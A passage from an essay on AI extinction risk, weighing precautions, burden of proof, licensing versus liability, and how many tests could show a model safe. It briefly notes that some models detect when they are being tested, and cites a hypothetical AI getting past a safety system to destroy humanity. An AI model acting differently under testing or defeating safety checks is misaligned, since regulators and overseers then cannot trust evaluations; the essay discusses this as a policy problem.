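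These amounts are only illustrations. The estimates cover different periods and outcomes, some of which would leave most people alive. Valuing each life at $10 million would make every amount ten times larger, and counting future generations could raise them much further. The pattern is more reliable. Skeptics like those in the study have good reason to support a research programme costing a few billion dollars, even if it would remove only a thousandth of the risk. Whether they should support something as expensive as a long pause depends on how well it would work.

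A tenfold change in *f* moves the threshold as much as a tenfold change in the value of a life, and nobody has measured *f*. A useless precaution isn't worth its cost at any level of risk, though believers sometimes argue as if a high enough risk justified any precaution.

Some precautions might even make things worse. Grossi suggests that accidents at nuclear power stations frightened people away from nuclear research, which left the world with older and less safe reactors. Similarly, an AI ban could reduce research funding, so that if someone builds a powerful AI anyway, the methods for controlling it are out of date. Cappelen and colleagues worry instead about a precaution that works too well. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody feels the need for a ban, and a stronger AI gets past the same system in 2040 and destroys humanity.

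Both stories are invented, but a threshold calculation should allow for them. If the $1.2 trillion precaution has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, it cuts the risk by only a fiftieth on average, and the threshold rises from 0.15% to 0.75%. If the chances are even, the precaution doesn't cut the risk at all on average, so no level of risk would justify it.

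The answer also depends on whether people judge each step in AI development separately or all the steps together. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that the precautionary principle can permit every step in a series but forbid the series as a whole. If each new AI model adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, that may look acceptable beside the model's benefits, but 200 such models add up to about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each step also makes later ones more likely, and that the total must eventually cross any fixed limit. That is true, but a minister would still not know which model to stop.

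### What the stakes change

The stakes shift the burden of proof most on the question of whether to investigate the risk. The effort of investigating is small compared with the harm of extinction, so anyone who says the subject isn't worth examining needs an extraordinarily low estimate of the risk and very good reasons for trusting it. That position is hard to defend, and would be even if no famous scientist had signed the 2023 warnings.

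The stakes don't change the burden of proof for what to believe. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a believer who puts it at 20% both need enough evidence to support their estimates.

In policy, the stakes make even small probabilities of extinction matter, but they don't settle whether a particular safeguard is worth adopting. Opponents of a cheap and promising safeguard have to explain why it isn't, while supporters of an expensive one have to show that it would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost and that it wouldn't backfire.

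### The developer's burden

Many believers separately propose that whoever builds a powerful AI system should have to show that it is safe. Yampolskiy, the 2023 pause letter and the MONITOR Act all put this burden on developers in some form. The proposal doesn't depend on which side has the better argument about extinction. Developers create the risk, profit from the product and know more about it than anyone else, while other people bear much of the harm if it fails. Bengio's comparison with drug companies before modern regulation rests on the same reasons. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can support the proposal, as can someone who worries only about hacking. It places no burden on a professor who doubts the danger but doesn't build AI systems.

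Regulators can impose the burden before or after release. Licensing requires a developer to persuade a regulator that a model lacks dangerous abilities before selling it. With liability, the developer can release the model without approval but has to pay for any damage. This leaves companies more freedom and may work well for ordinary accidents. It works badly for extinction, since no one would survive to sue, and for any disaster that costs more than the company owns.

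Cappelen and colleagues suggest that some people might still prefer liability because it prevents fewer accidents, and a bad accident might persuade the world to ban dangerous research. They stress that they don't want anyone to cause accidents. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately left rules weak in the hope of a useful disaster would be treating the victims merely as a means of helping others.

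The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean tests would support a claim of less than one failure in 100. To reach Price's one in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million clean tests, and would have to repeat them for the next model. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Like the standard Yampolskiy proposed, requiring proof at that level would be a ban in practice, and people who want a ban should defend it openly.

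A workable rule would require less than proof. It could require developers to report specified tests, let outsiders repeat them, and explain how they would notice and stop a failure. Some risk would remain, as it does after drug trials, and governments would have to decide how much to accept.

They would also have to decide when the duty begins. A licence required only before a model goes on sale would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because one of the models involved was still unreleased.
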